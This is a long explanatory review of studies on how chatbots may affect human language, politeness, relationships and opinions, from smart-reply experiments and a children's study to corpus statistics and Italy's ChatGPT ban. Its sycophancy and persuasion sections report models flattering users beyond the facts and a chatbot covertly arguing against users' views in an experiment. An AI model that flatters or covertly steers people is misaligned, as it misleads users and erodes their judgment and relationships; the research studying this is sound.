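Most of the evidence about manners and social behaviour comes from randomised experiments, because there appears to be no record of manners over time comparable to the counts of "delve". Such a record would track how politely or directly people address each other in the same kinds of emails, forum posts or workplace messages, starting well before November 2022. It would be hard to compile because workplace emails are mostly private, forums gain and lose members, and a computer can recognise a particular word much more easily than a polite request.

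The evidence comes closest to showing a trend in people's manners towards AI. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which covers how people phrase requests to chatbots, suggests that these exchanges have changed as users have got used to AI. TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT* has figures only for December 2024, when 71% of UK respondents and 67% of US respondents said they were polite to AI. Neither source shows how people treat each other.

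### Speaking to colleagues in prompts

*Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* (2024), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a common worry that people who talk to chatbots all day may "adopt a lexicon of AI commands even when talking to other humans". Chatbots work best with precise instructions that would be rude in conversation. For the worry to come true, people would have to be curt with chatbots and then carry the habit over to people, but most respondents in the 2024 survey denied being curt with chatbots.

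Press accounts describe people who seem to have started talking to others the way they talk to chatbots. In one, a speechwriter's client who was used to editing with a chatbot began giving her bare orders to delete one phrase and move another. The story may well be accurate, but a busy client could have spoken the same way in 2019, before ChatGPT was released, and journalists are unlikely to write about clients who stayed polite. IBM's *are chatbots changing how you talk* describes a paper that uses the term "robotoid humanness" for a supposed effect in which people start talking in ways that machines can easily process. IBM adds that the researchers did not measure whether this happens.

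### Smart replies and tone

The best-known experiments on machine suggestions and conversational tone used smart replies, a simpler technology than chatbots that offers short suggested answers people can send with one tap. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports these experiments. In the first, 219 pairs of online workers chatted by text for about seven minutes and had to agree on three ways for Mechanical Turk, the site where they found work, to deal better with unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly assigned each person, independently of their partner, to have Google's smart replies or not, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

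People who choose to tap a smart reply may be more cheerful or less interested than those who type, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The team therefore used the random availability of smart replies as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much people use them but should have no other effect on the partner. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{change in one person's tone}}{\text{change in the partner's share of smart replies}},$$

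where both changes come from making smart replies available to the partner. If availability raised the partner's share from zero to 25% and the other person's tone by 0.05 points, the effect would be 0.20. That is the expected change if the partner sent nothing but smart replies.

The team measured tone with VADER, a program that uses a word list and rules to score text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). When partners used more smart replies, people's own typed messages became more positive, with an estimated effect of 0.208 ($p = 0.031$). Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, which corresponds to a shift of only about 0.03 points.

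A second experiment gives less reason to think that tone spreads in this way. The team gave 291 pairs either Google's usual smart replies, only positive ones ("I can't agree more"), only negative ones ("No you are not") or no suggestions. Conversations with negative replies were more negative than those with positive ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. But once the team removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the remaining text hardly differed between the groups ($p = 0.78$). The negative suggestions were openly hostile, so if people adapt their own words to the tone of suggested replies, this experiment had a good chance of detecting it. Most of the change in tone therefore came from the smart replies themselves, and the evidence that they affected what people typed unaided is one modest result among many tests.

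Hohenstein and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment how often they thought their partner had used smart replies. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). People who suspected heavier use rated their partner as less cooperative and felt less warmly towards them, although actual use improved both ratings. The suspicion may have caused the low ratings, but an unhelpful partner may also have seemed more like a machine.

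### How to score politeness, and how scoring fails

VADER measures positive and negative feeling, not politeness. It counts "sorry" and "pain" as negative in the polite request "Sorry to be a pain, but could you resend the file?" and "great" as positive in the curt "Great. Now do it again."

Automatic scoring of politeness usually starts with people rating sample messages. Many researchers rely on the linguistic idea of face, a person's wish to be liked and to be free from imposition. A request threatens the other person's freedom, and polite phrases soften the threat. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) provides a labelled dataset of 1,500 human-checked prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, covering five categories of politeness.

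A computer then learns which features predict the ratings. In a simple version, it adds up a weight for each feature:

$$\text{politeness} = w_0 + \sum_k w_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the message contains feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is the weight of that feature and $w_0$ is the starting score. Suppose the starting score is 0, "could you" and "thanks" are worth 1 point each, and a bare command costs 1 point. "Send me the figures" scores −1, and "Could you send me the figures? Thanks" scores 2. But "Could you try reading my email this time? Thanks" also scores 2, though it is plainly an insult.

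A language model that reads the whole message should detect more of the sarcasm. It still needs information about who is speaking to whom, because "shut the door" is ordinary between sisters and rude to a client. A new version of the model may also score the same sentence differently, so researchers would have to score old and new messages with the same version, as Yakura and colleagues did when they transcribed all their podcasts with one speech-recognition model.

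Even a perfect scorer would run into the problem of tool use. Suppose 60% of the requests in a company's emails were polite in 2022. By 2026, chatbots draft 30% of the requests, and 90% of those are polite, while the share among requests that people write themselves has fallen to 50%. The overall share is then

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62.$$

The company's emails have become slightly more polite, but its staff have become ruder when they write without a chatbot, so the emails are a misleading measure of how their manners have changed. Unscripted speech avoids this problem, as it does for vocabulary, but researchers would need recordings of ordinary conversations, not just podcasts, where guests tend to be more polite than usual.

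### Children and the word "bungo"

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a small laboratory study, tested whether a conversational habit learned from a machine carries over to people. In the study, 22 children aged five to ten talked with an animated character on a tablet. A hidden researcher controlled the character, which told each child that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the character slowed down, and the other eight learned it after one to three reminders.

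The children then talked to a second character, to a parent and to an unfamiliar researcher, each of whom also slowed down without mentioning the word. Parents repeated the test at home within about a day and reported what happened.

| Conversation partner | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |
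| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |

The children learned to say "bungo" within minutes and carried the habit over to people, but selectively. Most waited patiently while the researcher dragged out a question, and a few exchanged amused looks with their parent. They said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, and several parents called it an inside joke.

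With so few children, the percentages are rough. The 95% interval is about 46% to 85% for parents in the laboratory and 7% to 39% for the researcher. The difference is probably real, but its cause is less certain. The researcher always talked to the child after the parent did and slowed down for only three questions, and children may have been more willing to interrupt a chat than an interview. The study also had no group of children who learned the word from a person, so it doesn't show that machines are especially good at teaching habits.

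"Bungo" also differs from the habits that worry parents because it was new, funny and useful, and the parents had agreed to play along. A child who gets used to ordering a voice assistant around already knows that adults disapprove of such orders, which might make the habit less likely to carry over. But that habit would have years to form, while "bungo" had only a few minutes. The later picture game by Yakura and colleagues showed that adults also reuse a chatbot's words, but it tested a choice between harmless synonyms, not a change in courtesy.

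### Three weeks with a companion

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested whether a companion chatbot affects people's relationships. The study randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent timestamped screenshots as proof. Of the 155 who completed the study, 78 used the chatbot and 77 played the games.

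The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers friendships, family relationships and a sense of belonging. They also gave similar answers when asked how their daily task had affected their social interactions and relationships. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of respondents from the chatbot group said they had continued chatting, compared with 62% from the other group who said they had continued playing.

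This is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary adults over three weeks. With about 77 people per group, however, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{78} + \tfrac{1}{77}} \approx 0.45$$

standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. The participants were also paid to use Replika, whereas people who seek out a companion app may use it for hours a day and over several years.

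The chatbot group did report a stronger desire for company, conversation and support on days 7 and 14 (1.95 against 1.46 on day 7, on a scale from 1 to 5), but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but participants rated only whether they wanted company or someone to talk to "right now", which chatbot users might also want from the chatbot.

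### What the humanlikeness result can show

The paper's abstract gives more prominence to the finding that people who saw Replika as more humanlike, for example by crediting it with feelings or consciousness, reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives (a rank correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano propose that people who want to connect see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that this makes it affect their relationships more. They call the finding a possible "cause for concern".

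Participants rated the chatbot's effect on their social interactions and relationships from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The impact score is the distance from the neutral answer, 4, so answers of 1 and 7 get the same score. When the researchers distinguished helpful from harmful effects, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more helpful effects, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. Seeing the chatbot as humanlike made no detectable difference on the separate social health scale.

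The word games are a revealing comparison because some players attributed humanlike qualities even to them. The proposed chain has two links, and the indirect effect of wanting to connect is the product of their strengths.

| Group | Wanting to connect → seeing the task as humanlike | Seeing it as humanlike → reported impact | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Word games | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

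The second link, which would make humanlike chatbots socially powerful, was equally strong for crosswords. It may come from something more general, such as people's tendency to give strong answers to every question or to speak well of an activity they enjoyed. The first link does seem specific to the chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned the activity, not how humanlike people found the chatbot, so random assignment doesn't help show that either link is causal. People whose social lives improved for other reasons may have become fonder of the chatbot and described it in more human terms. A better study would randomly assign people to a chatbot that talks like a friend or one that talks like a machine, then measure their relationships without asking them to judge the chatbot's impact.

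Larger trials have been less reassuring, though not always better designed. Guingrich and Graziano describe one by Fang and colleagues, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. The trial randomly varied the type of voice and the topic of conversation, but everyone used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the average changes would have happened without one. Participants also chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

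### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

How a chatbot treats people may matter more than whether they have one. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done. On general requests for advice, human answers approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "47% higher", which must mean percentage points. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post about the version published in *Science* in March 2026, puts the highest rate for any model at 94%, or 55 points above the human average.

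Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. This is a strict comparison because strangers on Reddit have no friendship to protect. A close friend might also have sided with the writer, and the study doesn't measure how often friends do.

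Two experiments tested the consequences. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined being the person at fault, and then read a chatbot's answer that either approved of that person's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own past. The team had set up the chatbot to be either flattering or not. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

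| Experiment | Belief in being right, flattering compared with not | Willingness to repair, flattering compared with not |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. The effect on willingness to repair held when the team accounted for personality, attitudes to AI and whether the chatbot wrote in a humanlike or machine-like way. The result for writing style is relevant to Guingrich and Graziano's theory because it suggests that flattery can have this effect without a humanlike manner.

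Random assignment shows that the type of chatbot caused the difference. But no group thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the flattering chatbot made people less willing to apologise or the critical one made them more willing. If the difference came mostly from the critical chatbot, replacing a flattering chatbot with a critical one would make people more willing to apologise, but people who use a flattering one would be about as willing as people who use none.

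In the live chat, nobody had heard the other side of the story either. Refusing to apologise is sometimes right, so a fall in willingness to make amends isn't always harmful. The harm is clearer in the first experiment, where readers had at least judged the person to be in the wrong.

Both experiments measured intentions minutes after the conversation. The *Science* version, which has 2,405 participants, also included an exploratory measure. According to Lee's post, the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% on this measure. Researchers would still need to follow up weeks later, and ideally ask the other person, to find out whether fewer conflicts were resolved.

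*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five preregistered studies involving 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. One study followed a sample representative of the US population for three weeks. By the end, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. When offered a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because they thought its advice was better.

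This is the strongest evidence so far that chatbots can change how people feel about each other. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Replika study, which was much smaller, used a broader measure of social health and let people chat about whatever they liked. Lower satisfaction also doesn't mean that people were treating their friends worse or seeing less of them.

### Opinions

Flattery strengthens users' existing views, but a chatbot can also argue against those views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

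| Form of persuasion | Change in attitude, standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is tiny. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two averages would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect, although adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce the error. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put participants in persuasive conversations that people can avoid in daily life.

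That conclusion applies to ordinary use, but the result depends on how often the topic came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy, so the small average effect could hide a larger one on the few who discussed it often. The covert chatbot also always contradicted its users. A chatbot that quietly agreed with them might have more influence, as the flattery experiments suggest, and because it would push different people in different directions, their opinions could move further apart without changing the average.

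The gap between 1 and 21 points may also shrink with time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured opinions immediately after persuasive conversations and again in September 2026. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. If the 21 points faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, about 3 would remain. In another experiment, the AI and professional canvassers asked people to donate part of a real payment to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

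An older experiment suggests that writing assistants can also influence people's opinions. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's bias affected both the posts and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. This influence was less open than in a debate, but every participant had to engage with the topic, which may explain why it had more effect than chance remarks over eight weeks. Writers may also have come to believe an argument because they had just written in support of it. Participants took the survey right after writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

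Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power chatbots show in these studies has not carried over to the real world. A later result from Velez and colleagues fits that view. But the absence of visible cases is limited evidence, because a shift of a point or two across a whole population would be hard to notice and even harder to trace to chatbots.

### When a habit becomes a norm

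None of these experiments measured a norm, because they recorded what people said, felt or intended and not what they expected of each other.

Researchers measure a norm by asking people at least four things about a practice: whether they do it, how many others they think do it, whether they approve of it, and how many others they think approve. The answers can differ. In an invented example, 60% of staff in each of two offices have sent a colleague a condolence note that a chatbot wrote.

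| Question | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who have sent such a note | 60% | 60% |
| Average guess at that share | 20% | 60% |
| Share who think it acceptable | 55% | 80% |
| Average guess at the share who think it acceptable | 15% | 80% |

Two offices can send the same number of machine-written notes but have different norms about them. In office A, most people send these notes and privately see nothing wrong with them, but they hide their use of AI because they think others would be offended. The old norm against such notes therefore still holds. In office B, people expect the notes and believe that everyone accepts them. A researcher who only counted the notes would miss this difference, even with a perfect AI-text detector.

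When asked how acceptable an action is, people may give the answer that makes them look good. Some researchers therefore pay each participant whose rating matches the one most others give, which rewards people for reporting the shared standard rather than their own opinion. This works less well if the group contains two communities with different standards, because participants then have to guess which standard to match.

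Games played for real money can show whether people will enforce a norm. For example, an observer given £5 might see that one player has sent another a chatbot-written apology, and could pay £1 to reduce the sender's money by £3. The observer gains nothing by paying, so the payment is a sign of real disapproval. The low ratings for suspected users of smart replies point to similar disapproval, but the raters gave up no money. A weakness of these games is that people may punish a stranger in a laboratory for something they would forgive in a friend.

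To detect change, researchers have to repeat the same questions or games with comparable samples over several years. Small changes need very large samples. In the live chat about people's own conflicts, the interval that Cheng and colleagues report implies that willingness to repair had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Suppose that one person in ten talks to a flattering chatbot about a conflict and becomes 0.49 points less willing to repair it. The population average then falls by 0.049 points, or about 0.026 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a survey would need about

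$$2 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.026}\right)^2 \approx 23{,}000$$

people in each of two rounds, over four times as many as in Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of US adults. Asking the same people each time would reduce the number. So would concentrating on teenagers or heavy users, if researchers had a reason to expect a larger change among them.

Some surveys from before ChatGPT included related questions, such as whom people turn to for help. Researchers could repeat those questions word for word and use the earlier answers as a partial baseline, but no earlier answers exist for questions about chatbot-written apologies.

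## What the studies can attribute to chatbots

Every study so far compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without chatbots, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that comparison.

| Case | Comparison | Rival explanation it makes unlikely | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker words in biomedical papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | The same words' earlier trend | Steady growth that began before ChatGPT | Authors who use the words unaided |
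| Flagged web pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | Pages from before ChatGPT | A detector with a constant error rate | People who now write like chatbots |
| Marker words in 17 podcasts (Anderson and colleagues) | Synonyms in the same shows | More talk about the same subjects | A new mix of speakers, ordinary language change |
| Marker words in 824,634 podcast episodes (Yakura and colleagues) | A synthetic control made of other words | A steady earlier trend | Scripted introductions, new topics |
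| Synonyms in a picture game (Yakura and colleagues) | Random choice of the chatbot's words | Differences between participants | Whether the effect lasts |
| The fall of "delve" in abstracts (Geng and Trotta) | Chatbot words with less publicity | A fall in chatbot use | Newer models that avoid the word |
| Variety of style in three archives (Sourati and colleagues) | The same archives' earlier trend | Steady earlier convergence | New authors, changes in text length |
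| Style of conference papers (Kosch and colleagues) | Four decades of the same conference | New topics as the only cause | New authors |
| Variety of ideas in messages (Qiu and colleagues) | The trend just before each model update | Gradual change in who uses the site | New tasks, automated traffic |
| Willingness to apologise (Cheng and colleagues) | Random assignment to a flattering or critical chatbot | Differences between participants | Which of the two chatbots had the effect |
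| Social health of companion users (Guingrich and Graziano) | Random assignment to word games | Lonely people choosing chatbots | Small or slow effects |

The randomised experiments best isolate the effect of chatbots, but the ones in the table lasted from minutes to three weeks. The archives cover years and whole professions, but nobody randomly assigned people to encounter chatbots. None of these studies shows that chatbots caused a lasting change in the language people use without a chatbot's help.

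### Why there is no untouched group

ChatGPT reached most of the world on the same day, so researchers have few regions without it to compare against. If language shifted in 2023, anything else that changed that year could also be the cause.

Even countries without official access to ChatGPT are poor comparison groups, because people there may still use chatbots. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a study of Italy's temporary ban, lists China, Russia and North Korea as countries that had already banned ChatGPT. Yet Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 82% of biomedical papers from China in 2025 had help from a chatbot.

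Some researchers compare groups that have more reason to use a chatbot with groups that have less. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) compares native English speakers with authors grouped by the family of their native language. After ChatGPT's release, the English of authors in the Latin and Ural-Altaic groups improved relative to that of native English speakers. Speakers of other Germanic languages showed no significant difference. But native English speakers use ChatGPT too, so the comparison measures only how much more one group changed than the other. If chatbots had improved everyone's writing equally, the estimate would have been zero.

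Archives rarely record who uses a chatbot and how much. Even if they did, comparing users with non-users would not be enough to measure the effect, because the two groups talk to each other. Suppose half a population uses chatbots, and as a direct result users say a certain word 20% more often. Hearing the word from other people then raises everyone's use by another 10% of the original level. Users now say the word 30% more often than before, non-users 10% more, and the population as a whole 20% more. A researcher who assumed that non-users show how everyone would speak without chatbots would estimate the effect at 20 percentage points for users and 10 for the population, missing half of the population's actual increase.

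Yakura and colleagues illustrate this kind of spread with a simulation in which people copy words from their neighbours in a social network. A source that always used a particular word and had links to many people spread it much further than a randomly placed speaker who also always used it. The word also reached people who had no contact with the source. The simulation shows how a chatbot could influence non-users, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

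Attributing changes in language to chatbots is harder now that people use many different models. Yakura and colleagues describe the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release as a rare opportunity for research, because millions of people were using one model with distinctive habits. When GPT-3.5 edited arXiv abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the originals. The ratio was about 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which uses the word less than people do. If half of a company's staff used a model that favours a word and half used one that avoids it, the two influences could cancel out in the average. Researchers could then detect them only with a record of who used which model.

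### Changes in the make-up of an archive

A word can become more common in an archive without anyone using it more. Let $w_g$ be the share of the archive's text that comes from group $g$, such as a genre or a set of authors, and $f_g$ the word's frequency in that group. The overall frequency is

$$q = \sum_g w_g f_g,$$

so $q$ changes whenever the shares do. Suppose "Figure", with a capital, occurs 500 times per million words in scientific books and 20 times in other books. If science grows from 10% to 30% of the archive, the overall frequency rises from 68 to 164 per million, although no group of writers has changed its habits.

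In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) examined a collection of millions of scanned books that researchers have used to trace cultural change over two centuries. They found that the capitalized "Figure" overtook "figure" in the 1960s, most plausibly because the collection contained more and more scientific texts, which capitalize the word when they refer to illustrations. The collection also holds roughly one copy of each book, so a prolific but obscure author counts for more than a bestselling author who wrote little. "Frodo", for example, appears in the fiction collection in the mid-1950s and then mostly declines, though *The Lord of the Rings* kept gaining new readers. Pechenick and colleagues conclude that only one of the English collections they examined, the second version of the fiction set, is largely free of the influence of scientific and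 professional texts.

*Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (Bollen and colleagues, 2021) searched more than 14 million books for phrases typical of cognitive distortions, the exaggerated negative patterns of thought associated with depression and anxiety. The phrases had surged since the 1980s, to levels above those of both world wars, and the paper suggested that economic change, new technology and social media might be involved. In *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) objected that the mix of books in the collection had produced the surge. Novels use "I" and express despair more often than chemistry textbooks do, so a growing share of novels could produce a curve that looks like a decline in a society's mental health. Bollen's team replied that growth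 in the share of fiction was unlikely to explain the surge, citing a null model among other checks. If the objection is right, there would be no change in people's thinking for social media to explain.

The samples in the chatbot studies also change in makeup over time, though on a smaller scale. Lex Fridman's long interviews make up a larger share of the later podcasts in Anderson and colleagues' collection, and the CHI conference published more than twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2021. Researchers can partly correct for this by calculating a word's frequency separately for each group and weighting the results by each group's 2022 share, but this only accounts for groups they know about. Following the same authors from year to year is better when enough of them keep publishing.

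Chatbots may also change an archive's make-up, for example by helping people publish in English who would otherwise have struggled to. Fixing the shares at their 2022 values would remove that effect. Removing it is right for a study of how writers have changed, but a study of what readers now encounter should include it.

### Words that wander by chance

Word frequencies change over time even in an archive whose make-up stays the same. People learn words from the limited sample of language they happen to hear, so one form can become more common relative to another without anyone preferring it. Linguists call this neutral drift, a term from genetics.

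In the standard model, each new generation of $N$ uses copies its words at random from the previous generation. If a word occurs $n$ times, and $n$ is a small share of $N$, chance changes the word's frequency by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ per generation. That is 10% for a word with 100 uses and 1% for a word with 10,000, so rare words drift much more. The number of uses is an abstraction that also reflects how people remember and pass on words, so a word count does not give it directly.

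Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, tested whether drift could explain real changes in English, including past tenses such as "sneaked" and "snuck". (The study later appeared in *Nature* with Newberry as first author.) If $v_i$ is one form's share at time $t_i$, their test rescales each change as

$$Y_i = \frac{v_i - v_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2\,v_{i-1}(1-v_{i-1})(t_i - t_{i-1})}}.$$

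Drift moves a share further over a longer gap, or when the two forms are about equally common, and the denominator corrects for this. Under pure drift, the rescaled changes should average zero. If they lean consistently in one direction, something is favouring one of the forms.

The team could reject random drift at the usual threshold for only six of 36 verbs. Four of the six were becoming irregular, as "snuck" replaced "sneaked" and "dove" replaced "dived", contrary to the usual expectation that verbs become more regular. The team also showed that grouping years into longer periods can make a purely random series look like a smooth S-curve, so an S-curve is weak evidence that anything other than chance made a word more common.

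That grouping of years also affected the test. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with different groupings. Most groupings flagged three to seven verbs, close to the original six, but often different ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" were flagged under most groupings. The finding that drift could explain many changes therefore held, but the result for a particular verb often depended on the arbitrary choice of grouping.

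*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that avoids some of the older test's assumptions, which had failed in 27.8% of the cases compared. The method gives strong evidence that something favoured "burned" and "spilled". The older test could not reject drift for these two forms, but that did not show that drift was the cause. The method also dated Spanish spelling reforms with good accuracy from word frequencies alone, so the effect of a sudden outside influence can be detectable in such data.

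The original test would work poorly for "delve" because it needs two forms that compete for the same function, and "delve" competes with "explore", "examine", "dig" and others. Karjus and colleagues also point out that the test has little statistical power when a change is very strong and fast, because most of the series lies before or after the change.

Yakura and colleagues' placebo test also addresses drift. Its 100 comparison words had tracked "delve" for six years, so they should have been about as prone to drift, but none departed from its own control as sharply as "delve" did. Drift is also as likely to lower a word's frequency as to raise it, yet 28 of the 36 words that GPT favours most rose relative to their controls. If each word had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of 28 or more rises would be about 1 in 1,700. The true chance is higher,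 because words that suit the same topics or speakers tend to rise together. Drift could therefore plausibly explain the rise of a single rare word in 17 podcasts, but it is a poor explanation for the rise of a group of words that a model favours.

### Taking the chatbot away

In the spring of 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after Italy's data-protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The interruption affected one country and had nothing to do with how Italians were writing, so it is a natural experiment, an event that separates people into groups almost as an experimenter would.

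*Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of programmers in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The effect on those who lost access was probably larger, because some users got round the ban. If a third of the programmers did, and their output didn't change, the fall among the rest would be about 13% (8.7 ÷ 2/3). The coding assistant GitHub Copilot also remained available, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out, so programmers could still get some help from language models.

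A study of language could compare Italian forum posts or work emails with Spanish ones before, during and after the ban. Journal articles would be much less useful because authors write them months before they appear.

Such a study would reveal tool use because people can't paste from a chatbot they can't open. Internalisation would hardly respond, since a habit that built up over months doesn't disappear in four weeks. Let $h_t$ be the extra uses of a word per million that people produce unaided in month $t$. If they lose a share $\delta$ of the habit each month and gain $g$ from a month of normal exposure, then

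$$h_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,h_t + g\,e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is 1 in a normal month and 0 in a month without chatbots.

Suppose a word's natural frequency is 10 per million, pasted chatbot text adds 16, and habit adds 4. Each month, people lose 5% of the habit and gain 0.4 from exposure to chatbot text. In a normal month, the habit would grow to 4.2 and the total to 30.2. In a month without chatbots, the pasted text would disappear and the habit would fall to 3.8, for a total of 13.8. The two totals differ by 16.4, of which 16 comes from tool use and 0.4 from interrupting the habit. No realistic study could detect a difference of 0.4. At this rate of forgetting, the habit would take over a year to halve. Exposure also wouldn't stop completely during a ban, because people could still read machine-written text from abroad.

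An interruption can, however, show how much internalisation has already happened. In the example, the word stays 3.8 per million above its natural level while nobody can paste it from a chatbot. A real excess would also include text from people who evaded the ban or had saved old drafts, and researchers would need to know the natural level to calculate it.

Service outages offer the same opportunity more often. *The Economics of Generative AI* describes a customer-support centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to agents. When the system failed, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had. After one month with the assistant, agents handled chats during an outage hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had often followed its suggestions but not among those who had mostly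 ignored them.

These results concern speed, and agents may simply have learned the answers to customers' questions. Messages from less and more skilled agents also became more alike once they had the assistant, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But agents could send the assistant's suggestions unchanged, so the increase could reflect copied text as well as changes in the agents' own writing. Messages typed during outages would help to separate the two, although outages were rare and the chats during them may not have been typical.

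### Giving it to some people first

Access that arrives in stages also creates a comparison group. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied a tool on the petition website Change.org that drafts a petition from a short description. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from October 2023, but Australians had to wait another eleven weeks. The team used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in the country that waited from the change in the countries that didn't:

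$$\text{effect} = (y^{\text{early}}_{\text{after}} - y^{\text{early}}_{\text{before}}) - (y^{\text{Australia}}_{\text{after}} - y^{\text{Australia}}_{\text{before}}).$$

Anything that changed equally in all four countries cancels out, including the use of ChatGPT itself.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | +49% |
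| Median reading level, in US school grades | 8 | +1.5 | +19% |
| Variety of vocabulary within a petition | 0.80 | +0.049 | +6% |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 | +23% |

Petitions used a more varied vocabulary but became more similar to each other. This combination could reconcile the conflicting studies of writing style, and here there is good evidence that an AI tool caused it. The similarity score reflects meaning as well as style, so the tool may have made people's arguments more alike, not only their sentences. The changes do not appear to have helped the petitions. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, though the data are also compatible with no change.

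A change in who was writing doesn't explain the longer petitions. Among people who wrote one petition before the tool became available and one afterwards, the second was 39% longer. Among people who had the tool for both petitions or for neither, the second was only 6% or 7% longer.

The design's weakest part is that Australia was the only country that waited. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second of the eleven weeks, and any effect the referendum had on Australian petitions would distort the estimates. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

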